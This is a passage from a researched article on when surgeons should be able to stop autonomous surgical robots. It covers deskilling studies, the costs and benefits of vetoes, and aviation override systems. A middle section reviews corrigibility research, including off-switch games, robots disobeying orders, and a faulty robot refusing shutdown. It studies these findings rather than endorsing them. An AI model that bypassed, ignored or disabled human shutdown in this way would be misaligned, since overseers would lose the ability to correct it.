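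Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times what they had been.

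The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else might have caused the fall. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests the extra work may have left doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. The fall was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could partly reflect an unusually good period beforehand.

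The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it seems, because doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, as before (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Any additional growths they missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

Later studies have not confirmed the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

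| Doctors | What they looked for | Found without AI, before exposure | Found without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | Adenomas | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. These doctors had found more polyps while the AI was on (39.5%), but they do not seem to have learned much from it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are less reliable. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp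 after exposure were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for polyps of this size, but a smaller one is possible. Both studies could be right if exposure to AI mainly makes doctors miss very small growths.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is also reassuring. It followed doctors at a single centre for three years and analysed 4,712 patients, half of whom had colonoscopies with AI. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had a high detection rate before AI was introduced maintained it, and the others showed no significant change.

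The evidence on whether AI weakens doctors' ability to spot growths is therefore mixed, and the larger and later studies suggest it doesn't. But this doesn't disprove Hodson's prediction, because the colonoscopists still guided the camera, examined the bowel and removed growths themselves, while software marked the screen. Hodson's surgeons would do far less. Their trainees might never become competent, whereas even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

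### Keeping the skill alive

Hodson thinks high-quality virtual reality training is the best hope for preserving a surgeon's judgement, but gives no figures for how well it would work. Some evidence suggests that simulators can help beginners. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, a review by Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), includes a simulator study of 26 novices, in which those who practised with an autonomous camera scored higher for speed and accuracy. But learning to manage a camera is different from recognising, after years of mostly watching, that a robot is about to cut the wrong duct.

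Way and colleagues doubt that training will cure perceptual errors. They write that extra training has had disappointing and short-lived effects on these errors in other high-risk occupations. They are more hopeful about teaching surgeons what particular warning signs mean, which a simulator could do by repeatedly showing them an extra duct or an incomplete X-ray and asking them to explain it. But they mostly favour changing the technology, for example by taking X-rays of the ducts more often.

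Hospitals could also reserve some operations for surgeons to perform without the robot. Suppose a hospital with five surgeons removes 1,000 gallbladders a year. To give each surgeon 34 operations, enough to join the busiest group in the Swedish registry, it would have to reserve 170, or 17%. If the robot were safer than the surgeons, those 170 patients would face extra risk so that the surgeons could protect later patients.

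The colonoscopy studies test this idea indirectly, because doctors in both the Polish study and the single-centre study still did about half of their examinations without AI. Detection fell in the Polish study but not in the other. Regular manual practice may therefore help, but if AI caused the fall in Poland, such practice did not prevent it. Surgeons may need to do more than keep practising manual surgery, because their habit of looking carefully could still weaken.

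Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers test two other remedies: AI that explains its output, and cognitive forcing techniques, which make people think a decision through before they accept a machine's answer. In surgery, the observing surgeon might have to point out the cystic duct before seeing which structure the robot had chosen. This would keep the robot's choice from influencing the surgeon's, but the same illusion could still lead both to choose the wrong structure.

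### The two rates that matter

To decide how much weight an alarm deserves, a hospital needs two numbers:

detection rate = dangerous moves that raise an alarm / all dangerous moves

false-alarm rate = harmless moves that raise an alarm / all harmless moves

A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a surgeon who stopped the robot at every move would detect all the dangerous ones. The two rates tend to rise and fall together, since a surgeon who intervenes at the slightest doubt will catch more errors but interrupt more good moves. Better information, such as a second camera angle, could raise the detection rate without causing more false alarms.

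The colonoscopy studies report how many patients had at least one growth found by the doctor, not what share of all growths the doctor found, so they do not measure either rate. The tunnel study cannot provide a proper false-alarm rate because the robot eventually failed in every tunnel.

Research on surgical robots has rarely measured how reliably a watching surgeon notices a robot's errors. In 2021, Battaglia and colleagues found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected patients' outcomes. Colan and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons autonomously, about 70% of which involved guiding a camera. These studies used artificial models, simulations or tissue outside the body, and reported results such as workload, speed and user satisfaction. Neither review gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for surgeons watching an autonomous robot. SRT-H, the robot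 trained on pig gallbladders, completed its eight test procedures without human intervention, but researchers testing whether a robot can recover from its mistakes have a reason not to stop it.

Both rates are hard to measure in real operations. Once a surgeon stops the robot, nobody can be sure whether the move would have caused harm. Dangerous moves may also be rare. If a robot made one in every 300 operations (an assumed figure), researchers would need about 30,000 operations to observe 100. Even then, a surgeon who detected 50 of them could have a true detection rate from about 40% to 60%.

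A simulator avoids both problems, because researchers can insert as many errors as they like and let each one run its course. But the surgeons would know that errors were coming. In the bile duct study, surgeons who suspected an injury found it on nearly every X-ray, while those who did not suspect one missed about four in five. A simulator would therefore probably make surgeons look more reliable than they are during routine operations.

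## When is it worth stopping a robot that is usually right?

Researchers have not measured how often an observing surgeon's alarms are right, but assumed rates can show what would follow from them. Suppose that 2% of a robot's unorthodox moves are harmful, and that the surgeon is alarmed by 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 such moves, the surgeon would raise 180 correct alarms and 1,960 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a move is harmful once the alarm has sounded:

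P(harmful | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.018 / 0.214 ≈ 8.4%

This surgeon notices nearly every danger, but more than nine in ten of the surgeon's alarms are false because there are 49 harmless moves for every harmful one. An alarm still raises the probability of harm from 2% to 8.4%. If the surgeon raises no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.25%.

### What a veto is worth

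A designer might conclude that the robot should ignore an alarm that is wrong so often. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the harmful moves are. Let a harmless unorthodox move gain 1 unit over the usual technique and a harmful one lose *L* units. If the surgeon stops the robot, the operation continues with the usual technique, which counts as 0. A veto is a stop that the robot must obey. The average value of an unorthodox move is then:

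robot alone = 0.98 − 0.02*L*

robot with a surgeon's veto = 0.784 − 0.002*L*

The surgeon's veto needlessly stops good moves worth 0.196 units, but it also prevents nine-tenths of the harm, a benefit of 0.018*L*. The veto is worthwhile when 0.018*L* is greater than 0.196, or when *L* is above about 10.9. Although the robot is right in over nine alarms out of ten, stopping it at every alarm is worthwhile if the loss from a harmful move is more than 11 times the gain from a good one.

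*L* depends on what the move is for. If a good move saves five minutes of operating time, 10.9 units equal about 55 minutes, and an injured bile duct is clearly worse than a 55-minute delay. If a good move spares the patient an injury as serious as the one a bad move would cause, *L* is only 1, and the surgeon should let the robot continue.

The hospital's third choice is to forbid unorthodox moves and stay at 0. A robot working alone does worse than that once *L* passes 49. With the veto, it does worse once *L* passes 392, because the surgeon misses one harmful move in ten. So if the harm is grave enough, a robot that errs in 2% of its unorthodox moves should not make them, even when a surgeon can veto them.

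These figures are based on the assumption that a stop comes in time to prevent all the harm. If half the harm is done before the surgeon reacts, the veto is worthwhile only when *L* is above 21.8.

### When stopping does harm

The calculation changes if stopping has a cost of its own, *s*, which the patient bears whether the alarm was right or wrong. The veto then beats the robot alone only when:

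*L* > (0.196 + 0.214*s*) / 0.018

If *s* is 5, the threshold rises from 10.9 to about 70. It rises this much because the surgeon stops about 12 moves for every harmful one caught, and each of those stops does the patient some harm.

Surgery often has no safe state to stop in because the patient's condition keeps changing while the instruments are still. Bleeding is the clearest case. *Autonomous Robotic Suction to Clear the Surgical Field for Hemostasis* (2020) points out that any manipulation, even suction or grasping, can cause bleeding. It divides the control of bleeding into four stages: clearing away the blood, finding the source, gripping the vessel and closing it. A robot that stops while gripping the vessel may still be holding back the bleeding, but if it stops just after clearing the blood, blood fills the view again and that work is lost.

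Letting the robot finish doesn't guarantee success either. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) tested a supervised robot that suctioned blood with one arm and sealed tissue with electric current using the other. On seven injuries to spleen tissue outside the body, it sealed an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface, so a surgeon who waited for it to finish would still have had to treat about a sixth.

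Stopping the robot can harm the patient even when nothing is bleeding. When surgeons remove a kidney tumour, they usually clamp the vessels that supply the kidney, which then goes without blood until they finish. If the robot stopped, the kidney would go without blood for longer. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes failures of da Vinci robots reported to the FDA. In one case, staff could not clear an error, so the surgeons changed to open surgery after 3.5 hours. A stuck instrument may cause only a short delay, but it may also press into tissue and perforate it.

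The cost of a stop therefore varies from one step to the next, and so does the best arrangement. The examples and costs in this table are assumed:

| When the surgeon would stop the robot | Cost of a stop, *s* | Robot alone is best | Robot with a veto is best | Usual technique is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a cut begins | 0 | *L* below 10.9 | *L* from 10.9 to 392 | *L* above 392 |
| During a cut, with no bleeding | 1 | *L* below 22.8 | *L* from 22.8 to 285 | *L* above 285 |
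| With the kidney's vessels clamped | 3 | *L* below 46.6 | *L* from 46.6 to 71 | *L* above 71 |
| Halfway through closing a bleeding vessel | 5 | *L* below 49 | Never | *L* above 49 |

In the last row, stopping the robot does so much harm that a veto is never the best arrangement. The threshold of 70 applies only once the robot has begun an unorthodox move and the surgeon can no longer return to the usual technique without loss. If *L* is 60, the robot should never have started the move, but once it has, letting it finish does less damage (an expected loss of 4.1 units) than stopping it (a loss of 5).

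The best time to object is therefore before the robot starts something it can't safely abandon. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built on this principle, which cuts tumours out of artificial kidneys made of gel. The robot scans the kidney, estimates where the hidden tumour lies, and displays a plan for the next cut. It does not move its cutting arm until a human supervisor approves. Over eight operations the robot made 77 cuts, and supervisors asked for a new plan 20 times. The robot removed all eight tumours whole, with a layer of healthy tissue around them.

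Those refusals added little time. Two of the operations used copies of the same kidney, and the one with eight new plans took about 464 seconds longer than the one with a single new plan. That is roughly a minute for each extra refusal, and some of the delay may have come from a suction gripper that lost its hold. Nobody knows how many of the 20 rejected plans would have cut into the tumour, but a delay of about a minute each was acceptable even if the supervisors were wrong about most of them.

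If the supervisor stops this robot in the middle of a cut, the arms halt within a hundredth of a second of the command, but the supervisor has to notice the problem first. The robot cuts at 2 millimetres a second and aims to leave 6 millimetres of healthy tissue around the tumour, so the supervisor has about three seconds to do that. The gel kidneys don't bleed, which makes a halt much safer than it would be in a patient.

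### How the surgeon's errors change the answer

When a stop costs nothing, the threshold is the number of harmless moves for each harmful one, multiplied by the false-alarm rate and divided by the detection rate. In the example this is 49 × 0.2 / 0.9, or 10.9. Other surgeons would give very different results:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right | Veto beats robot alone if *s* = 0 | Veto beats robot alone if *s* = 5 |
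|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 27% | *L* above 2.7 | *L* above 21 |
| 90% | 20% | 8.4% | *L* above 10.9 | *L* above 70 |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | *L* above 4.9 | *L* above 34 |
| 50% | 20% | 4.9% | *L* above 19.6 | *L* above 123 |
| 99% | 50% | 3.9% | *L* above 24.7 | *L* above 153 |
| 20% | 20% | 2% | *L* above 49 | *L* above 299 |

By this measure, a surgeon who notices only half the dangers but rarely objects without cause has a more useful veto than one who notices nearly all of them but objects to half of what the robot does. A surgeon who already catches 90% of dangers has little room to improve detection, so reducing false alarms is the most promising improvement. But the threshold only marks the point where a veto becomes worthwhile. When *L* is very large, missed dangers matter most, so the surgeon with the higher detection rate protects patients better.

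The surgeon in the last row objects to harmful and harmless moves equally often, so an objection gives no information about whether a move is harmful. This surgeon's veto helps only when *L* is above 49, because the robot's unorthodox moves then do more harm than good, and stopping any of them at random is an improvement.

A better robot also weakens the case for a veto. If only 0.2% of unorthodox moves were harmful and the surgeon's rates stayed at 90% and 20%, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right, and the threshold would rise to about 111. This argument could support Hodson's robot, but only if its rate of harmful moves were known for patients like the one being operated on.

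### Why a robot might accept being stopped

So far, the designers have decided whether the robot must obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise *U*, the value of the action to the human, but only the human knows *U*.

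If the robot acts at once, it can expect the average value, E[*U*]. If it waits for a perfectly rational human, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so the robot can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If *L* is 20 in the surgical example, a robot that is 98% sure of its move can expect 0.58 from acting alone and 0.98 from waiting for a perfect surgeon, a gain of 0.40. The gain comes from the information in the surgeon's choice. A power cut would also stop the robot, but it would stop good and bad moves alike, so the robot would gain nothing from it.

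With the surgeon who misses 10% of harmful moves and stops 20% of harmless ones, waiting is worth 0.744, and its gain over acting alone shrinks to 0.164. If *L* is only 5, waiting is worth 0.106 less than acting alone, and a robot built to do the best for the patient would bypass the surgeon. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

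They also derive a formula for a human who makes mistakes. It assumes that the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action of value *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad. The second is the value that would be lost if the human made the reversals at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks towards zero and only the second term remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Designers can't simply make a robot doubt everything, because an underconfident robot is of little use.

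Their model underestimates how often surgeons make serious errors. It assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, and that they permit a move worth *U* with probability π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. Under this formula, a surgeon who wrongly stopped 20% of moves worth 1 unit would permit a move that did 20 units of harm about once in a trillion times. Yet surgeons in Way and colleagues' study cut the wrong duct despite the high stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes this assumption and works out what the robot should do for any belief and any pattern of human error. It finds that the choice depends on only five statistics, but a designer would still need to measure how surgeons err.

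The game also assumes that asking the human has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, shows that when asking does have a downside, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. The essay also finds that when the game repeats, a robot told to shut down may stay on, because it could still find a better action in a later round. Letting the human give a third instruction, "wait", removes the incentive to stay on.

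A "wait" instruction would also suit surgery wherever the robot can safely hold still. Suppose a pause carries a penalty of 0.1 units and gives the surgeon time for a second look. If the surgeon then withdraws three-quarters of the false alarms and, by mistake, a tenth of the correct ones, the veto would be worthwhile when *L* is above about 4.3, instead of 10.9.

### When obedience costs value

In the off-switch game, the robot chooses before it hears from the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a case closer to a robot overruling a surgeon, in which the robot has already received an order and must decide whether to follow it. The human knows what matters but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates what the human wants from the whole history of orders, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

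If the robot's model of the problem is correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and it does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. The advantage is eventually larger when the human makes more errors, but it takes longer to appear because that human's orders are weaker evidence of what they want. In the surgical example, compulsory obedience loses 0.196 units when the surgeon stops good moves.

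The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A surgical robot, for instance, might measure only operating time and blood loss. The surgeon might then stop it because the join it is making in the bowel looks likely to leak a week later. Stopping adds time and saves no blood, so the robot could explain the order only as human error, and would disregard it even though the surgeon had noticed a risk the robot could not measure.

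Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, because it had more ways to explain an order, but it still eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its own model would have led to the same action. If the model often fails to match the orders, it is probably missing features, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

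That advice is more compelling in surgery. Each round of the simplified game is independent, so a robot that wrongly disobeys loses only that round. But if a surgical robot ignores a stop and cuts an artery, the damage affects the rest of the operation.

### A dispute about facts

Both of these models assume that the human knows which outcome is better and the robot has to find out. In an operating theatre, the robot and the surgeon usually have the same goal. For example, both aim to leave the bile duct intact but disagree about which of two tubes it is. The surgeon doesn't know whether the move is good any more than the robot does, so surgery has no counterpart to the perfectly rational human of the off-switch game, who permits an action only when it is good. Some disputes are about goals, such as whether to risk a nerve to remove more of a tumour, but sudden alarms rarely involve disputes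 of this kind.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the off-switch game to disputes about facts by giving the human and the machine different information. If one knows everything the other knows, that one can safely decide alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best machine sometimes acts without asking.

Their example is an assistant that deletes files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which one its code was written for. Old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New code gains 5 on the new system but loses 5 on the old one, which it crashes. If all four combinations are equally likely, the pair averages 1 when the assistant always asks, and 1.75 when it runs old code on its own and asks only about new code. The assistant does better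 by acting alone when a mistake would do little harm and asking the human when a mistake could be disastrous.

Surgery is a mixed case of this kind, because the robot and the surgeon each have information the other lacks. The result supports letting a robot make minor, recoverable movements without asking. It supports overruling the surgeon much less, because the assistant in the model acts before the human has objected, whereas an alarm is evidence that the surgeon may have seen something. Garber and colleagues also assume that the human is rational and that asking carries no penalty. They show that sharing information isn't a simple cure by constructing cases in which the best machine defers less often when the human is better informed or the machine can send more messages.

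*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this type will respect a shutdown request under four conditions, including that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. But a robot has no direct way to know what the surgeon noticed, and the surgeon in the worked example makes unnecessary requests about 20% of the time. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a surgical robot would stop when told to.

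### Can the robot vouch for itself?

Hodson's robot responds to the alarm by citing its data, but its confidence comes from the same data and sensors that the alarm gives reason to doubt. If the camera image has led the robot to mistake one duct for another, the robot will calculate the risk for the wrong duct and may report that the risk is very low. Faulty sensors have caused accidents in other machines in this way.

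By Bayes' rule, the odds that a move is harmful after an alarm are 0.018 to 0.196, or about 1 to 11. A report of high confidence should lower those odds only if the robot is more likely to be confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in 95% of harmless moves and 95% of harmful ones, the probability of harm stays at 8.4%. Citing the robot's good record after the alarm counts the same evidence twice, because the 98% used in the calculation came from that record.

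For comparison with their main system, Kilmer and colleagues tested a robot that scanned the kidney only once, then calculated its movements as if the tumour kept its shape and moved rigidly with the gripper. The tissue stretched, but the robot could not detect the resulting error. It cut into the tumour in three of four operations, and the supervisor halted the fourth because two tools had come too close together. The robot calculated that it was leaving a safe margin every time. A supervisor was also present for the three punctures, but a person can't easily see a cut into a hidden tumour, and the researchers may have wanted to let the comparison finish.

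*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the same circularity can stop a robot designed to defer from deferring. In Carey's example, one robot in ten has a sign error in its program that makes it mistake a disastrous action for an excellent one in half of cases. The robot follows a shutdown instruction only if it calculates that it should, and the faulty robot calculates that it shouldn't. These cases make up 5% of the total and lose 50 units each, so on average the robot is worse than useless whatever the human does. If engineers instead build the robot to shut down whenever it is told to, the human can achieve an average of 0.9 units. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified component, not on the whole program being free of errors. He adds that this fails if the robot can find a way to avoid the situations in which the shutdown mechanism works.

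*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach by ranking deference to humans strictly above task success in the robot's goals, so deference no longer depends on the robot's uncertainty. Kilmer and colleagues' robot has a physical version of Carey's component. Its emergency halt runs at a lower level than the planning software, and an assistant can unplug the cutting tool.

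An independent check can justify dismissing an alarm if it would probably contradict the robot when the robot is wrong. Suppose that, after an alarm, the team uses a different kind of imaging to identify the duct, and the result supports the robot in 95% of harmless moves but only 10% of harmful ones. If the result supports the robot, the probability of harm falls from 8.4% to about 1%, and stopping is worthwhile only if *L* is above 103. If it contradicts the robot, the probability rises to 62%. A second program that analyses the same camera image would be much less useful. If the same flaw in the image affected it, so that it supported the robot in 80% of harmful moves, its agreement would reduce the probability only to 7.2%.

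The surgeon's alarm needs the same scrutiny if it is based on the same image the robot used. A surgeon who usually detects 90% of harmful moves may detect far fewer of those caused by a misleading image.

Kilmer and colleagues suggest adding ultrasound or fluorescent imaging to their robot and alerting the surgeon when the two methods disagree. They also propose that the robot request a new plan when its estimate of the anatomy is uncertain. This use of self-assessment isn't circular in the same way, because the robot's reported doubt serves as a reason to stop rather than a reason to trust it. An independent check is hard to get in time, however. Ultrasound can't pass through the air gaps that cutting leaves in a kidney, and changing instruments to use it would keep the kidney without blood for longer. The team may therefore have to do its checking before the cut, when stopping would still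 do little harm.

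## Where do machines already overrule their operators?

Some knee-replacement robots stop a surgeon from sawing outside a planned zone, and several aircraft systems can contradict an air traffic controller or act against a pilot's commands. Their records give some idea of when a machine can safely have this authority, and whether similar authority would be justified for a robot continuing an unorthodox dissection.

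### Boundaries around a bone

Mako, the joint-replacement robot, has a haptic boundary, a limit on where the cutting tool can go. Before the operation, software builds a model of the joint from a scan, and the surgeon approves a plan for which bone to remove. During the operation, trackers attached to the bones let the computer follow their movement. The surgeon holds and pushes the saw. The arm moves freely inside the planned zone, resists at the edge, and shuts off the saw if the surgeon forces it further.

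The robot can block a movement but never makes a cut on its own, so it is only at level 1 on the autonomy scale. The boundary applies while the surgeon cuts with the arm, but the surgeon can revise the plan or finish with ordinary instruments. Because the surgeon approved the boundary beforehand, the robot is enforcing the surgeon's own decision against a later slip of the hand.

The computer acts on the measured positions of the bones and the saw. If a tracker comes loose, the boundary will be in the wrong place and the arm will enforce it just as firmly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ArthroCut* that commercial knee robots can perceive little of what changes during an operation. This matters less for bone than for soft tissue. Attanasio and colleagues consider this kind of robotic assistance a solved problem for some joint replacements, but not for soft tissue.

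The evidence that these robots follow the surgical plan is stronger than the evidence that they improve patients' outcomes. Lu and colleagues cite clinical studies in which robots improved implant alignment and reduced the number of badly aligned implants, and others that suggest fewer repeat operations in selected patients. In a randomised trial of partial knee replacement in Glasgow, Bell and colleagues (2016) found that surgeons placed implants more accurately with a robot. Gilmour and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in overall function between the two groups two years after surgery. The groups also received different implants, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the robot, let alone of its boundary.

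### An instruction that outranks the controller

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, gives airline pilots a last-moment instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and recalculates the danger every second. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, describes the main test as an estimate of the time left before the closest approach:

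τ = (*r* − *D*²/*r*) / *v*

Here *r* is the distance between the aircraft, *v* is their closing speed, and *D* is a safety distance that ensures a warning even when they close slowly. At airliners' usual cruising heights, *D* is 1.1 nautical miles and the threshold is 35 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 710 knots would reach that threshold when about 7 nautical miles (13 kilometres) apart. If they are also at nearly the same altitude, or soon will be, TCAS compares a climb with a descent and normally selects whichever leaves more space. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one pilot climbs while the other descends.

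Pilots usually have to carry out a collision-avoidance instruction themselves, although on many Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall or the ground take priority. The instruction typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest and ends once the danger has passed.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, partly because of confusion about whether to obey TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, or a controller. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes how a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both and for a third aircraft, which he was handling from another workstation. Maintenance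 work had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen and disabled his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller, who did not know about either TCAS instruction, repeated his order. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

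The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet. The aircraft would probably have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, or if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The aircraft were in danger because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The BFU blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction, as well as incomplete and contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while its operator's regulations prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS.

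In a letter after the accident, ICAO (2002), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, pointed out that training guidance from 1997 already included the rule that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. The BFU recommended writing this rule into the international requirements and applying it whether the controller's order came before, during or after the TCAS instruction. The UK CAA's current *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow TCAS despite a conflicting order and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

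Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS instructions. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports a radar study covering nine million flight hours, in which pilots followed 38% of the instructions and ignored or did the opposite of 58%. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the study could not directly determine whether noncompliance made flying less safe.

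Many TCAS instructions also look unnecessary to pilots. In over two-thirds of European cases, TCAS intervenes while the aircraft are still at least as far apart as controllers must keep them. But pilots can't reliably identify a needless instruction at the time, and a short climb or descent usually does little harm. It therefore makes sense for them to obey every instruction, even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

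### Taking control for a few seconds

TCAS relies mainly on the pilot to act, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, can fly an F-16 fighter itself. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* explains that if a crash is likely, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid it. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the manoeuvre begins at the last instant and that the pilot can override it.

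Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a tight turn, after which his aircraft dived towards the ground. His instructor repeatedly called on him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, Auto GCAS levelled the aircraft and saved him. The system did not overrule the student, because he could not make a decision. It could contradict a conscious but disoriented pilot, and for that pilot the ability to override it matters more.

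In tests, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If we treat each recovery as an independent trial, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.18%, or about one in 560. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. These counts of successes have no comparison group, but they are still fairly convincing because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly crash. A patient's recovery after a robot overruled a surgeon would be less convincing, because the surgeon's choice might have worked just as well.

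The engineers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots need to fly low and make violent manoeuvres. A system that interrupted them whenever they flew near the ground would catch more dangers but make the aircraft much less useful.

### Limits on what a pilot can command

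Airbus's flight-envelope protection works more like a haptic boundary, leaving the pilot free to fly as usual within set limits. In normal operation, an A320's computers will not let the pilot bank beyond 67 degrees or raise the nose until the wings stall, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The computers use measurements from several sets of sensors and intervene for as long as the aircraft is at a limit. The protection weakens or disappears if they detect enough faults. Pilots have no dedicated button to cancel it, but they can cause the same change by switching off some of the units that process the sensor readings.

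A machine with several sensors can still act on a false measurement. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 flown by Qantas suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report traced this to one of three data units, which sent false readings that the flight computers failed to filter out. In 2014, two of the three sensors measuring the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa A321 after it left Bilbao. Because the two false readings agreed, the computers rejected the correct one and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it.

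Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, lacked even that protection. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. It worked only when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted. If a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it could act again five seconds after they let go. Two other switches disabled it, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

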